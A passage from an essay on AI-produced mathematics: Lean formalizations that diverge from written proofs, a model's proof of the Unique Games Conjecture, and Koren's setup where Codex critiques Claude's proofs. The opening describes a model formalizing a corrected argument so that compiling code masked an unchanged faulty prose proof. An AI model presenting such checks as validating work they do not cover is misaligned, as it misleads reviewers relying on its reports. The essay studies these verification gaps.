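is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. Asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced code that compiled. The theorem is now certain, but the written proof is as wrong as before, and someone who saw only that the code compiled would have no reason to suspect it.

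Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and uses a different argument. The paper's estimate may still be correct, but the Lean code, which proves the main theorem, does not verify every step in the text. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this worst-case result is little guide to how often a translator fails on an ordinary paper. For now, people and model reviewers have to check the written argument. One such reviewer, Nie and colleagues' system, found mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints.

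### A proof by an unfamiliar route

A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in the same release is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot be inventive. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture, which had become one of the central open problems in theoretical computer science. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. In some puzzles nearly all the rules can hold at once, and in others almost none can. According to the conjecture, telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard when the variables have enough possible values, so there is almost certainly no efficient way to do it. This implies that for many practical optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is also NP-hard.

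Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, as writing that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test." A code here is a way of writing a value as a long string so that a few spot checks can reveal whether the string is legitimate. The model built a recursive code, which Moshkovitz compared to the work of aliens, instead of using the "long code" or "short code" that specialists already knew.

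This proof is consistent with the experiments in which models kept returning one familiar solution, because those experiments measured what models usually do, and the proof is one of the best results from about 4,000 problems. Moshkovitz also suspects that a more natural proof exists, so the strange construction may not have been necessary.

A reviewer who had only the text could easily have rejected the proof. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that reading it required AI help, and complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out using that work. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion. But the proof also came with a Lean certificate, and a proof checker applies the same rules whether a construction is strange or familiar. Aaronson wrote that, at the time, humans appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs.

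Other models are already helping to explain the proof. Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the whole proof and got one, according to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). A second model can help explain a proof even when a proof checker has made the model's verdict unnecessary, although its explanation may contain errors.

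### One model attacking another's proofs

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean's large mathematical library, so researchers have to build weaker checks. In *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), the economist Moran Koren tried three ways of doing this on one open problem, designing incentives that discourage students from seeking easy courses and teachers from inflating grades. Claude Opus 4.8 did the main work in all three runs. In the first, it wrote a proof alone, under strict instructions to leave no gaps. In the second, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute what Claude proposed, while Koren judged the objections and simulations tested some of the claims. The third was a larger project with several agents and a reviewer that had to approve each part.

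Codex overturned or weakened three claims that Koren had initially believed:

- Claude had claimed that a payment scheme left incentives unchanged in every case. Codex produced a small counterexample, which showed that this held only on average.
- Claude had claimed that the payments would balance, so that the scheme would need no outside money. Codex proved that this was impossible.
- Claude had introduced a special construction to make an estimate correct on average. Codex showed that the standard estimate already had this property.

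All three objections rest on something a person can check, such as a specific example or a calculation. But Codex also raised many false alarms. It treated standard conventions as errors, demanded unnecessary generality and overstated the importance of extreme cases. Koren doesn't count the false alarms but calls them a substantial fraction, and adopts the rule that "every output is a lead, not a verdict." Without someone to sort the objections, Claude might have weakened or abandoned correct results.

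Koren argues that a single confident pass would have let the false claim about balanced payments through. The evidence for this is mixed, because the model working alone explicitly declined to claim that its own payments balanced. The three runs also produced three different schemes, so they can't show how many errors each method would leave in the same proof. They do give a reason not to judge a proof by how finished it looks. The solo proof looked the most finished, although nothing outside the model had checked it, while the project with several agents was full of notes marking what remained unproven.

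Errors that Claude and Codex share are the main remaining risk, because Codex won't challenge a false lemma if it makes the same error. A simulation can expose a shared error if it happens to test the false claim, and an expert can if they recognize it. Neither safeguard is complete here, and Koren warns that the paper's mathematics remains unverified.

### Agreement and sameness

Two of Koren's runs, neither of which had access to the other's output, produced the same formula for how one student's enrollment or one teacher's grade affects the accuracy of everyone's records. Koren treats this agreement as a reason for more confidence in the formula, but it is a fairly weak one. Claude did the main work in both runs, and both started from the same paper, which already used the matrix the formula depends on.

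Conservative reasoning is harder to detect in everyday use than fabrication. An opposing lawyer can look up an invented case but has no catalog in which to find an argument that the brief should have made. A user who receives a sound, conventional answer usually has no reason to complain, even if thousands of others received nearly the same one. People can see the repetition only by comparing the work of many users, and neither the court database nor the DRACO scores include such a comparison. Jiang and colleagues, who found that many models used the metaphor of time as a river, took their requests from real users but generated the answers themselves. Their results therefore don't show how similar the texts would be after people had chosen among them and edited them.

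A convincing field study would compare people who do the same kind of work over the same period, some with AI and some without. Comparing texts from before and after chatbots became common is not enough, because topics and fashions change too. Measuring variety in both the models' suggestions and the finished work would also help, since people may reject the most predictable suggestions. Microsoft's Council could provide part of the data, because two companies' models answer the same real request and a third records the differences. The announcement does not report how often the two models' answers differed, or how often a difference led a user to a better answer.
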